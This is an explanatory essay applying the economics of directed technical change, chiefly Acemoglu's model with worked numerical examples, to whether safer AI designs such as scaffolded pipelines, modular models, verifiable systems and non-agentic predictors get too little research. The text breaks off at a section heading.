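# Directed technical change and whether safer AI designs are underexplored

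## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Directed technical change is the part of economics that explains why research improves one technology and not another. In this theory, profits, prices and past knowledge determine which technologies improve and how fast. Applied to AI, the theory raises the worry that the market may be leading companies to put most of their effort into a design that is hard to inspect and control, while designs that might be safer stay weak because they get too little research.

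Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) write in *A narrowing of AI research?* that technological change has "a direction as well as a rate", and they use the car as an example. An engineer can build a car around a combustion engine, a steam engine or an electric motor. Cars improved quickly for most of the twentieth century, but manufacturers made nearly all of that progress on combustion cars, which emit exhaust fumes.

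Economists who have applied the theory to AI mostly argue that research is going in the wrong direction for jobs and wages, rather than for safety. In *Distorted Innovation*, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) points to work arguing that AI researchers, who prize matching humans task by task, put too much into automation and too little into tools that help workers. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises the economists' case in the same terms. The safety argument relies on the same reasoning but needs its own evidence.

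### The dominant design and four alternatives

The dominant design is a large neural network that developers train end to end, increasingly by reinforcement learning, and deploy as a general agent. A neural network is a web of numerical connections. Developers don't write its rules by hand; training adjusts the strengths of the connections to improve the outputs. Reinforcement learning is training by reward. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples, train it further by rewarding good outputs, and then connect it to tools such as memory and a web browser. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a typical product. The user states a goal, and the model chooses which files to read, which commands to run and when to stop.

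Four other kinds of design are often called "safer". The definitions below explain only how each kind works, not whether it is safer.

A scaffolded design uses ordinary code and readable text to connect limited calls to a model, so a person can inspect the steps. For example, Agentless, a system for repairing software, has code that always runs the same stages (find the fault, write a repair, check the repair) and calls the model only for work within those stages.

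A modular design consists of separate parts with narrow functions, which engineers can understand, test or remove one at a time. GRAM, a training method from *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), is a recent example. It directs what the model learns about a given subject into a module reserved for that subject, and switching the module off later removes the capability. A developer could give trusted users the whole model and everyone else a version with some modules switched off.

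A verifiable design produces outputs or behaviour that someone can prove correct, or check mechanically, against a written specification. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, writes mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean, and a separate program accepts a proof only if every step follows. In the same year, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this kind of check from proofs to the behaviour of whole systems, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI".

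A non-agentic design predicts, explains or answers questions, but is not trained to pursue goals by acting in the world. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system with two parts. One generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities.

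The kinds overlap with each other and with the dominant design. Scaffolding is the most confusing case, because commercial agents already have a lot of it. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven coding agents, about four million lines, and found permission rules, memory systems, plug-ins and ways to launch further agents. Claude Code gives its model 43 tools. Scaffolding therefore has to be defined by which component chooses the next step. If it meant only a lot of ordinary code around a model, the design could not be called neglected. The code chooses the next step in Agentless, while in Claude Code the model chooses it within limits that the code enforces. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "scaffolding" for software that helps a model plan and pursue goals with less human oversight, which is nearly the opposite purpose.

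The boundary between modular and non-modular systems is also unclear. EMO, a language model by Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), contains 128 small "expert" networks, and a user can run a subset of them alone for a task such as mathematics. But the developers trained the model end to end, and their main motive was to save memory, with easier debugging as a possible further benefit. Scientist AI, which the non-profit LawZero is developing, is also hard to classify. In the design described in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate, auditable code carries out actions such as searching, so the larger system is a scaffolded one. The same announcement lists agentic extensions as a current research direction. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, also at LawZero, treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on what a system is able to do, how goal-directed it is,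 and how intelligent it is.

*AI Paradigms and AI Safety* distinguishes techniques (ways of making AI) from artefacts (the kinds of system that result). The dominant design combines a technique, end-to-end training, with an artefact, the general agent. Agentless keeps the trained network but drops the agent. GRAM changes the training, but a developer could still put the resulting model inside an agent. A single project can therefore belong to both the dominant design and an alternative, so any count of research on "safer designs" depends a good deal on how the counter classifies such projects.

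### Little research, too little, and the reason for it

People who say that safer designs are neglected may mean any of three things. The first is that these designs get little research, which can be checked by counting. The second is that they are underexplored, meaning that they get less research than would be best for society. The third is that path dependence causes the neglect, meaning that past advances in the dominant design have made further advances in it easier and so keep researchers working on it.

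These claims are very different. Steam cars get almost no research today, and few people think this is a mistake. To show that a design is underexplored, one has to say what further work on it would bring to buyers and bystanders, and compare that with what the same researchers would otherwise have done. Showing path dependence requires further evidence, since a design can be underexplored simply because nobody pays for the harm its rival does.

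The remedy depends on the cause. If the only problem were that developers don't pay for the harm they cause, making them pay might be enough. But if past investment also keeps researchers working on existing designs, a charge on harm works slowly. Acemoglu argues that a carbon tax with no effort to redirect research would likewise slow the move to clean energy and raise its short-run costs.

Klinger and colleagues describe three steps. First, a powerful but flawed design gains momentum among researchers and investors. People then explore fewer ideas, which creates a risk of lock-in. Finally, regret follows once the design's full drawbacks become clear. Their study covers the first two steps, and the third is still a prediction for AI.

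### Four terms from economics

What people spend on a product is at best a rough guide to its value to society. According to Acemoglu, Americans in the 2010s spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion a year on dietary supplements, for which there is no well-established evidence of effectiveness. Two of the terms below help explain how spending can draw research away from what benefits society most. The other two concern how much research shifts when incentives change, and whether it shifts back.

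An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make or buy a technology. Exhaust fumes impose such a cost, as does an AI agent that damages a stranger's computer system. Externalities can also be good. A laboratory that publishes a better way to check AI behaviour helps rivals who paid nothing for it, which economists call a spillover. Companies tend to do too much of what harms outsiders and too little of what helps them.

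A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, as a share of that cost. A product that costs $2 to make and sells for $3 has a markup of 50%. Inventors profit from the markup, so they prefer to improve products with high markups. Acemoglu uses the melanoma drug Yervoy, which went on sale in 2011 at $120,000 for four doses and extends life by about four months, to illustrate why companies may favour late-stage cures over prevention. Something similar would happen in AI if an agent that does a whole job sold at a much higher markup than a tool that checks the work. Evidence on actual markups is needed to tell whether it does.

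In these models, path dependence means that a year's research achieves more in a technology that already has many advances behind it. Lock-in is the extreme case, where research stays with the leading technology even though another would be better. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) draws a similar distinction, defining path dependence as the channelling of a trajectory and lock-in as the difficulty of reversing it. Its example is the British railway "gauge war", which an Act of Parliament settled in 1846. Railways also show a related mechanism that is easily confused with path dependence in research. A track gauge becomes more useful as more railways adopt it, because trains have to fit the track, whether or not engineers find the gauge easier to improve.

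The elasticity of substitution measures how readily users switch between two technologies when their relative price or quality changes. It is very high for two brands of petrol and near zero for left and right shoes. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% fall in the relative price of one technology raises its relative use by about 2%.

The direction of research depends on both path dependence and elasticity. If users are reluctant to switch, the lagging technology keeps its customers and its sellers can charge more, so researchers have a reason to return to it. In Acemoglu's model, all research ends up going to the leading technology when users switch readily and past advances greatly help later research.

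### What has to be true

The strongest claim is that path dependence leaves safer designs underexplored and that someone should do something about it. This claim holds only if five statements are all true.

1. An alternative exists that can do the job, or a useful part of it. Agentless is working software. Scientist AI is at an earlier stage, with a research plan and a mathematical safety argument whose assumptions LawZero still proposes to test by experiment.

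2. The alternative is safer at a tolerable safety cost, meaning the capability, speed or money that users give up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an agent that explains its reasoning in readable form but runs more slowly, and recommends measuring such trade-offs on realistic tasks. LawZero argues that for its predictor there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, a customer who wants the work done may still prefer an agent to an accurate predictor.

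3. Private incentives undervalue the alternative. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) expects an undersupply of exploratory safety research, because the costs come early and the results spill over to competitors. There is a real argument on the other side. Customers do not want unsafe agents either, and to that extent developers already earn something by making them safer.

4. The neglect persists by itself. This looks doubtful for alternatives that contain the same neural networks as the dominant design, since a better language model improves Agentless as well. It is more plausible for designs that need their own training methods, tools and specialists.

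5. Redirecting research would help. *Power Couple?* (2026) cites a 2012 climate model by Acemoglu and colleagues in which well-designed policy moves innovation towards clean technology and the shift outlasts the policy. It also raises an awkward puzzle: if policy can do this, why has carbon lock-in lasted so long, and if lock-in is so strong, why do transitions ever happen?

This argument is weaker than it seems because it needs all five statements to be true. Someone who gives each statement an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all five together about 33%. The consequences depend on which statement is false. If the alternatives are no safer, then little research on them may be the right amount. If only the claim of persistence is false, the designs may still be underexplored, but paying for safety or charging for harm could correct this without further measures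 to promote them.

Acemoglu lists five reasons why markets may misdirect research: externalities, markups, fashions among researchers, effects on inequality that prices do not reflect, and failures to coordinate on a better option. He concentrates on externalities and markups because economists can in principle measure them, and a government that corrects a measured distortion does not have to guess which technology will succeed. The catastrophic harms that Bengio and colleagues fear from agents are also externalities, but their likelihood is unknown, so the undervaluation claim, and with it the argument for redirecting AI research, cannot rely on measurement in the same way.

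### Where the theory comes from

The idea goes back to the British economist John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), he called a change in relative prices "a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", so when labour becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. In 1962, H. J. Habakkuk used the idea to argue that a shortage of skilled workers shaped nineteenth-century American machinery.

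In the 1960s, Charles Kennedy, Paul Samuelson and others turned Hicks's remark into mathematical models. *Localized and Biased Technologies* (Acemoglu, 2014) explains a weakness in these models. They assumed that firms chose whichever technology cut current costs fastest, but nobody could say why a profit-seeking firm would follow that rule. If firms maximised profit instead, the models no longer worked, because technology and ordinary inputs together gave increasing returns to scale, which is incompatible with perfect competition. In 1969, Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz added that research on one technique yields knowledge specific to that technique, an early form of the idea behind path dependence.

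The growth models that Paul Romer and others developed around 1990 solved this problem by letting inventors earn monopoly profits, which gives them a reason to invent. Acemoglu in 1998 and Michael Kiley in 1999 let those inventors choose among several technologies, to explain why new industrial technology favoured educated workers just as such workers were becoming plentiful. Hicks's logic suggests that inventors economise on whatever is scarce. The newer models add an opposing effect, because a larger pool of graduates is also a larger market for the machines that graduates use. If the elasticity of substitution is high enough, the effect of market size outweighs the effect of scarcity. Economists later applied the framework to medicines and to clean and dirty energy. *Distorted Innovation* extended it to the general question of whether markets steer innovation in a good direction.

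A separate line of thought began with the risks of technology. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on commercially attractive technologies will probably fail, but that people can still affect the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed a policy of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines would come before biological weapons. Bostrom included superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because he thought it would help with other dangers, which shows how much the policy depends on knowing in advance which technologies will protect us.

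Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, brought the idea to a wider policy audience and made that dependence explicit. The approach is useful only where people can anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing, and they judge that both are sometimes possible. They propose advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies early. Their model case, low-emission energy, is a substitute because it does the job of fossil fuel with less damage. Agentless is a substitute for a general coding agent in the same sense. Scientist AI could be a substitute in scientific research, but Bengio and colleagues also propose it as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions before they happen. In that role, it would make the dominant design easier to keep using.

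## How research divides between two designs in the basic model

In the simplest model of where research goes, the one in Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation*, it matters a good deal whether an alternative design replaces the general agent or supports it. Acemoglu applies the model to automation, health care and energy, and applying it to rival AI designs is an extension of his work. Here, technology 1 is an alternative design, such as Agentless or Scientist AI, and technology 2 is the dominant design.

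### The parts of the model

Buyers want a final service, such as working software, which firms can produce with either design or a mixture of the two. The designs are imperfect substitutes, so buyers use more of whichever gets cheaper without abandoning the other. Each design has a stock of ideas, N1 for the alternative and N2 for the leader, and a larger stock makes the design more productive. The ratio n = N2/N1 is the leader's technological lead. In the original model, the ideas are varieties of machine. In AI, an idea might be a sellable training method or a sellable way of checking outputs.

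A fixed number of researchers choose which of the two designs to work on. Anyone who has a new idea gets a small monopoly on it. Imitators can copy the idea, but less efficiently, so the inventor can charge a markup as long as the price stays low enough that imitators can't undercut it. Researchers work on whichever design earns them the most, and they ignore any harm to outsiders because nobody charges them for it.

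The model's assumption of a fixed pool of researchers looks wrong for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. But the size of the pool does not appear in Acemoglu's formula for the balance between the two technologies. The assumption that researchers pursue profit is a more serious simplification, since many academics and non-profits such as LawZero choose their research for other reasons.

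The model also needs a law by which old ideas help to produce new ones. A researcher on the leading design produces new ideas at a rate proportional to

N2^((1+δ)/2) × N1^((1−δ)/2)

and for a researcher on the alternative, N1 and N2 change places. The parameter δ (delta) lies between 0 and 1 and measures path dependence. At δ = 0, both stocks of ideas help every researcher equally. At δ = 0.6, a stock of ideas about agents that is 1% larger makes researchers on agents 0.8% more productive and researchers on the alternative only 0.2% more productive. The difference between those two effects is δ.

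The other important parameter is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between the specialised workers who use each technology. A second elasticity, ε (epsilon), measures how readily buyers switch between the finished products. The two are linked by σ = 1 + αβ(ε − 1), where αβ is the share of specialised labour in the cost of production. In Acemoglu's figures for energy this share is about 0.28, so a σ of 2.5 corresponds to an ε of about 6.5. The formulas below use σ, so anyone who measured how readily customers switch between AI products would have to convert the result before using it here.

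### When researchers return to the lagging design

A researcher's pay is the number of ideas they produce times the profit on each. Researchers working on the leading design produce more ideas but earn less profit on each, and the sizes of both differences depend on n.

1. Profit depends on price. The profit on an idea is proportional to the price of the product it improves, raised to the power 1/(αβ).
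2. Price depends on the lead. A more advanced design produces more, which pushes its price down. The leader's relative price is proportional to n^(−αβ/σ). Substituting this into the first step cancels αβ, so the relative profit on an idea for the leader is proportional to n^(−1/σ).
3. Productivity also depends on the lead. Dividing the law for the leader by the law for the alternative shows that a researcher on the leader has n^δ times as many ideas.

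Multiplying the last two results gives the relative return to working on the leader, which is proportional to

n^(δ − 1/σ)

If σ is 2.5 and one design has a tenfold lead but the two are otherwise alike, an idea for the leader earns 10^(−0.4), or 0.40, times as much as an idea for the alternative. If δ is 0.2, a researcher working on the leader has 1.58 times as many ideas as one working on the alternative. The relative return to working on the leader is then 0.63, so research flows to the alternative. If δ is 0.6, a researcher working on the leader has 3.98 times as many ideas and the relative return is 1.58. Research then stays with the leader, which extends its lead and raises the relative return further. These values are illustrative, though σ = 2.5 and δ = 0.2 are close to what Acemoglu finds for car technologies.

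The outcome depends on whether δ is below or above 1/σ, which is 0.4 in this example. Below it, every researcher in the model works on whichever design has fallen behind its balanced position, until the balance returns. Above it, almost any starting point leads to lock-in, where only one design continues to advance. Real researchers don't all move at once, so the model predicts the direction of movement better than its speed.

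Much depends on the assumption that the designs are otherwise alike. Suppose instead that demand for the leader is stronger, so that with equal stocks of ideas it would pay researchers 58% more. With δ at 0.2, a tenfold lead is then the point of balance. If research on the two designs is otherwise equally productive, about 86% of researchers work on the leader at this point, yet there is no lock-in, because research would shift towards the alternative if demand did. So a count showing that most AI research goes to the dominant design can't establish whether there is lock-in.

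A large enough subsidy can overcome lock-in. With δ at 0.6 and a tenfold lead, work on the leader pays 58% more than work on the alternative, so a subsidy of more than 58% would bring researchers to the alternative, counting current profits only. The subsidy could shrink as the gap closed and stop once the alternative pulled ahead, because path dependence would then favour the alternative. Waiting raises the subsidy needed, which would have to exceed 151% at a hundredfold lead.

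When δ is above 1/σ, researchers can't escape lock-in by themselves, even though the neglected product sells at a high price. Acemoglu proves this in the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, using a simpler version of the model without history. A researcher who switches alone to the other design loses the benefit of everyone else's work, and this loss outweighs the higher price. "Everyone works on agents" and "everyone works on the alternative" are therefore both stable outcomes. In the version with history, past advances determine which one occurs.

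All this assumes that the alternative competes with the leader. Because δ is below 1 in the model, lock-in is possible only if σ is above 1. If Scientist AI served as a guardrail, buyers would use it together with an agent, which means a low σ. If σ were 0.5, then even with δ at 0.6 and a tenfold lead for agents, the return to working on guardrails would be about 25 times the return to working on agents. This result is reassuring, but it requires buyers to want the guardrail, and they may not want it much if the harm it prevents would fall on other people.

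### How far the market is from the best direction

As a standard for judging the market's choice, Acemoglu imagines a planner who assigns researchers to technologies but leaves prices and markups alone, partly because real governments often lack the information or the political support to correct them. Below the lock-in line, the ratio of the best lead to the market's lead is

n(best) / n(market) = [ (μ1/μ2) × (1+μ2)/(1+μ1) × (1−τ2)/(1−τ1) ]^(σ/(1−δσ))

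where μ is a design's markup and τ (tau) its externality. A ratio of 0.5 means that the leader should be only half as far ahead as the market puts it.

The externality τ is the harm that an advance does to outsiders, as a share of what the advance adds to output. A τ of 0.13 means that harm cancels 13% of the benefit. For fossil fuels, Acemoglu uses 0.13 when he counts only the damage that carbon emissions do within the United States, and 0.94 when he counts damage worldwide. At 0.94, the planner would end almost all research on fossil fuels. Neither figure is an estimate for AI, but 0.13 can represent a modest harm.

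If both designs have the same markup and only the leader does harm, the expression in square brackets is 0.87. With σ at 2.5, the exponent is 2.5 when δ is 0, which gives a ratio of about 0.71. The exponent rises to 5 when δ is 0.2, giving a ratio of about 0.50, and to 10 when δ is 0.3, giving a ratio of about 0.25.

The harm is the same in all three cases, but the correction is much larger in the last because path dependence is strong. If the planner cuts the reward for work on the leader by 13% to reflect the harm, some researchers leave and the lead shrinks. The leader's product becomes scarcer and more expensive until work on it pays as well as work on the alternative. Without path dependence, this happens when the lead has fallen to 0.71 of its original size. With path dependence, the departures also make the remaining researchers on the leader less productive relative to those on the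 alternative, which offsets part of the rise in price. At δ = 0.3, it offsets three quarters of the rise, so the lead has to fall to 0.25 of its original size. A market that ignores the harm therefore ends up much further from the best direction when path dependence is strong.

These ratios describe technological leads, which change more than the numbers of researchers do. In the earlier example, with a tenfold lead and δ at 0.2, the planner would want roughly a fivefold lead, and the share of researchers on the alternative would rise from about 14% to about 22%. The alternative is underexplored, but the best policy still leaves most researchers on the dominant design.

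A difference in markups works through the same exponent, and its effect depends on the share of the price that is profit. That share is a third at a markup of 50% and about 29% at a markup of 40%. If the leader's markup is 50% and the alternative's is 40%, the distortion is slightly larger than the one from the externality. The table gives the ratio of the best lead to the market's lead for each distortion separately and for both together, with σ = 2.5.

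| δ | Exponent | Externality of 0.13 | Markups of 50% and 40% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

But high markups also keep a product's use below the best level, which gives the planner a reason to want more of it. Acemoglu shows that the attraction of the extra profit outweighs this, so the market still puts too much research into the product with the higher markup. In health care, he estimates markups of 46% for companies that specialise in prevention and 170% for those that specialise in cures, which makes profit about 32% of the price in prevention and 63% in cures. In AI, either design could have the higher markup. If the verifiable design did, perhaps because customers in aviation or medicine would pay for proof, the two distortions in the table would nearly cancel out.

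Close to the lock-in line, small errors in δ have large effects on the formula's result. At δ = 0.35, for example, the externality of 0.13 alone gives a ratio of 0.06. Acemoglu also warns that the formula holds τ fixed, although τ depends on prices, which change as research shifts, so the formula works best when distortions are small. It is exact only for the version of the model without history. In the version with history, the planner also counts what each design's ideas contribute to later research, and the *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* give no simple formula for the general case.

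Above the line, the planner, like the market, puts every researcher on a single design, and it may be the same one. Lock-in alone is therefore not evidence of a mistake. One would also have to show that the other design would have served society better with the same effort.

### Fads and other distortions

The formula covers only externalities and markups, two of the five distortions on Acemoglu's list. The model can represent a fad among researchers as a mistaken belief about how productive research on each design is. If researchers overrate the dominant design by 20% relative to the alternative, and σ is 2.5 and δ is 0.2, the dominant design's lead settles at about 2.5 times the level that accurate beliefs would produce. Reputation can have a similar effect if one line of work offers a better chance of becoming famous. Acemoglu suspects that AI is biased towards automation because of dominant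 companies and research approaches from the 1950s and 1960s, but he leaves it to future research to establish whether the bias exists.

Effects on inequality work like an externality. If a society already spends money to raise the incomes of low-skilled workers, a technology that makes those workers more productive reduces that spending, but the inventor receives none of the savings. A design that helps people with their work might have this advantage over one that does the whole job, even if the two were equally safe.

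Coordination can fail when a whole field stays with an inferior technology because nobody gains by switching alone. It can also fail when conditions change. Acemoglu argued in earlier work that markets invest too little in a variety of technologies, which leaves the economy exposed if the leading one runs into an obstacle. In AI, a serious accident or a new law might make general agents unusable for some purposes. Existing research on an alternative would then be very valuable, but the market may pay too little for it in advance.

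Acemoglu cautions that outsiders can hardly tell whether an untried approach would do better than the current one, or whether a field's enthusiasm for a topic is a fad. Researchers may neglect Scientist AI, a safer design, because it is unfashionable, or because they have correctly judged that it won't do what customers need. Its supporters' enthusiasm could also be a fad. Acemoglu also cites American defence research, where contracts offering open-ended support for new areas have led to more successful innovations than traditional contracts. That is some evidence for supporting a broad range of alternatives over one favoured design.

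### What nobody has measured for AI

No one appears to have estimated σ or δ for any pair of AI designs, or how much the two designs differ in markup and externality.

The closest evidence on σ comes from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), who studied sales of language models to developers through the marketplace OpenRouter and through Microsoft Azure in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. When a provider changes its price for a model by 1%, usage of the model through that provider changes by slightly more than 1%, though they could not fully rule out that prices were responding to demand. Their other evidence on switching is mixed. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took customers mainly from older Sonnets, and most companies that used several models gave more than 90% of their usage to one. But none of the ten leading models of December 2025 had existed in February of that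 year. Customers clearly do switch between language models, but none of this evidence measures how readily a company would replace a general agent with something like Agentless.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses σ for a different quantity, how easily AI companies can substitute computing power for research labour. It estimates this σ at 2.58, which is easy to confuse with the similar value in the examples above. When the number of near-frontier experiments replaces computing power, the estimate falls to about zero, meaning that a company needs experiments and research labour in proportion.

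Economists have studied how past progress in AI affects further progress, but they treat AI as a single technology. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities has recently made AI research about 9% more productive, below the 15% they calculate is needed. Estimating δ would require comparing how much a better language model helps people who improve agents with how much it helps people who improve a proof system or a fixed pipeline like Agentless. Automated research could move δ in either direction, weakening path dependence if automated researchers work equally well on every design and strengthening it if they are best at improving systems like themselves.

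The companies probably hold some of the necessary data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, but outsiders don't know what the experiments were. They found no data on what companies spend running AI models for research, and they ask the companies to publish both kinds of spending by research area. These figures would at least show how the companies divide their research between designs.

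Markups are no better known. Demirer and colleagues found that models with openly available weights were priced about 90% lower than closed models of similar measured ability. This suggests large differences in markup, but markups can't be calculated from prices without knowing costs, and nearly all the models in both groups belong to the dominant design.

The largest gap is that the model treats the externality, τ, as a known number, whereas estimates of the harm from general agents range from very little to catastrophe. With σ at 2.5 and δ at 0.2, the dominant design's lead should be about 5% smaller if τ is 0.01 and about 97% smaller if τ is 0.5.

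## Models with uncertain harm, racing and safety-conscious customers

The basic model assumes that the harm from each design is known. It also leaves out how many researchers are already working on the same problem and gives customers no reason to pay for safety. Other economic models drop one or more of these simplifications. Several strengthen the case that alternative designs are underexplored, but one gives reasons for putting even more research into the leading design, sometimes even after people have learned that it does harm.

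### Early leads and technologies held in reserve

In the basic model, a design keeps its lead because past research makes further research on it easier. A lead can also come from use. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) studies customers who choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Arthur wrote in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small events "are not always averaged away". Suppose half of all companies would prefer a general agent and half a fixed pipeline like Agentless, and each design gets better with every company that adopts it. If most early customers happen to prefer the agent, it may improve so much that the other companies choose it too. The pipeline then stops gaining customers and stops improving, even if it would have become the better product.

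Expectations can make this worse, because a company that expects others to choose agents has a reason to choose them too. Arthur also concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily move an economy off such a path. That is less hopeful than the basic model, in which a large enough temporary subsidy works.

For AI, the argument requires that using agents improves agents much more than it improves the alternatives. That is doubtful when the alternative is Agentless, which calls the same language models as agents do. The argument is stronger for things only agents need, such as plug-ins and staff who know how to supervise agents.

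Companies may also neglect a design because its customers don't exist yet. Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, considers research on a technology that will become profitable only in the future. By then, someone else has usually improved on the original invention and taken the sales, so the first inventor earns little even though the later work builds on theirs. For example, demand might take ten years to arrive on average, while a newer version replaces any invention after two years on average. If the chance of each event stays constant over time, the inventor has only a one-in-six chance of still owning the best version when the customers come. A planner would support more varied research than the market does, and the economy would grow faster.

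Customers for safer AI designs might appear when a law requires proof that certain software is safe. New AI methods replace old ones quickly, so someone who invents a safer design before then is less likely to profit from it. But Acemoglu expects researchers with unusual interests or beliefs to correct part of the bias against technologies that are not yet in demand, and AI has many such researchers. The value of developing alternatives in advance also depends on how long they take to develop. If automated research could bring a neglected design up to date in a few months, society would lose less by waiting until it needed one.

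### Racing and crowding

Competition can distort the direction of research even when every invention has customers waiting. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identify two distortions. Firms race to finish easy projects before their rivals, although harder projects would be worth more. Among difficult inventions, they favour those where they can keep more of the value. As Gans (2024) summarises their argument in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, firms also give too little weight to how many later inventions a line of research might make possible.

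Racing discourages alternative designs that take a long time to develop. A method for proving that a whole system behaves safely may take many years, while a company can often improve an existing agent within months. Racing therefore works against verifiable designs, but it would not work against a fixed pipeline like Agentless, which is quick to build.

Correcting the direction of research is difficult because a government would need to know what firms could have discovered but did not. Patents and prizes reward the inventions that exist. In a version of their abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017), Bryan and Lemus add that patents and prizes may do worse than no policy. A prize for a safer AI design would face the same information problem unless the people setting it could judge the value of untried designs.

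A different distortion arises when too many people work on the same attractive problem. Suppose one problem is worth $10 million and another $6 million. A researcher working alone has a 50% chance of solving either one, and two working independently on the same problem have a 75% chance between them. If both work on the larger problem, the expected value is $7.5 million, or $3.75 million each. If they split up, the total rises to $8 million, but the one who takes the smaller problem expects only $3 million, so both choose the larger one. The second researcher on that problem adds $2.5 million to the total expected value but expects to earn $3.75 million. The extra $1.25 million comes out of the first researcher's expected earnings.

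Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, show that markets can crowd researchers into "hot" areas even when inventors receive the full social value of what they invent, so patents don't help. In their one-period model, the bias disappears only if doubling the number of researchers raises the chance of success by the same factor however many there were to begin with. In one rough calculation, the best allocation of researchers produces up to about 20% more value than the market's.

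Crowding does more harm when researchers can move on to new problems. A good problem that nobody solves this year is still available next year, but researchers get no reward for leaving it until later. When one team succeeds, its rivals also have to move to other problems, and they lose something by switching. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that these losses can be far larger than the 20%. Bryan and Lemus assume instead that researchers lose nothing by switching and don't duplicate each other's work. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to put everyone on the most valuable project and move them to the next when it is finished, so crowding may do no harm.

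General agents are a hot area, and rival companies that keep their results secret probably repeat one another's work. But two features of AI weaken the argument. First, the pool of researchers is growing fast, whereas Hopenhayn and Squintani assume it is fixed. They acknowledge that if researchers were in unlimited supply, crowding in one area would take nobody away from another. Second, agents are not a single problem. If research on agents contains hundreds of separate open questions, a few of them may be overcrowded even if the area as a whole is not.

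Companies may do too little research overall, even if some of it earns them more than it is worth to society. Bryan and Williams, in *Innovation*, give the example of a heart drug that is only slightly better than existing ones but takes nearly the whole market, so its maker earns far more than the improvement is worth. But they also report estimates that research in general returns at least twice as much to society as to the firms that pay for it. It could therefore make sense to add researchers to alternative AI designs without taking any away from the dominant one.

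### Harm that people discover only later

These models assume that people know what each technology is worth, but with AI, people disagree most about the harm. One response is to be careful about adopting a technology that would be hard to give up. Gans describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) in which society chooses between an old technology and a new one that may do damage. Gans also cites their work for the concern that AI may be hard to scale back once people depend on it.

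Suppose that a new kind of agent brings a benefit of 10 a year if it is harmless and a net loss of 15 a year if it is harmful, and that the chance of harm is 30%. If adoption can't be reversed, adopting the agent immediately has an expected value of 2.5 a year, or 5 over two years. Waiting a year while researchers find out whether it is harmful, and then adopting it only if it is harmless, is worth 7. But if companies could drop a harmful agent after the first year, adopting it immediately would be worth 9.5, and waiting would be a mistake.

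A company that replaces staff with an AI agent can switch the agent off in a day but can't quickly rehire the staff. The case for caution is therefore stronger for agents that replace whole departments than for agents that help programmers. This argument supports slower adoption more directly than research on alternatives, because the fallback in the model is the old technology. A good alternative design would still help, since companies could move to it more cheaply than they could return to the old way of working.

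Waiting is better in this example only because researchers learn about the harm in the meantime. Gans assumes that people learn about it only by using a technology. If so, they learn nothing by waiting a year, and adopting the technology permanently now is worth 5, compared with 2.5 for adopting it a year later.

Gans's own model has two new designs, either of which might be harmful. Each has the same probability p of being harmful, which is at most one half, and one design's harm says nothing about the other's. The larger the share of the economy that uses a harmful design, the more likely an incident is to reveal the harm. If there is no incident, the probability that the design is harmful falls to

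p(1 − I) / [p(1 − I) + (1 − p)]

where I is the share of the economy using it. With p at 0.3 and half the economy using the design without incident, the result is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. To see why, imagine 100 such designs, of which 30 are harmful. Use by half the economy exposes 15 of the harmful ones. That leaves 85 designs with a clean record, and 15 of those are harmful.

The probability of harm stays at 0.3 for a design that nobody uses, however safe it really is. The dominant design can therefore look safer than an alternative simply because people have tried it. If the whole economy used the dominant design without incident, its probability of harm under the formula would be zero.

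That conclusion is too strong for AI, because a clean record with today's agents is weak evidence about harm that only more capable agents could do. In the model, an incident settles whether a technology is harmful, but people still disagree about what real incidents with AI agents show. The equal starting probabilities are also disputable, since supporters of non-agentic and verifiable designs argue that the way these systems work already makes some harms less likely. An unused alternative with a starting probability of 0.1 would look safer than an agent at 0.18 that half the economy had used.

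People can also learn about harm through research. In an extension of the model, Gans replaces the share of the economy in the formula with the share of research. If nine tenths of research goes to the leader and researchers find nothing wrong, the probability of harm falls from 0.3 to 0.04 for the leader but only to 0.28 for the alternative. A lack of research on a design would then help explain why nobody can show it is safe.

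### When more research on the leader is better

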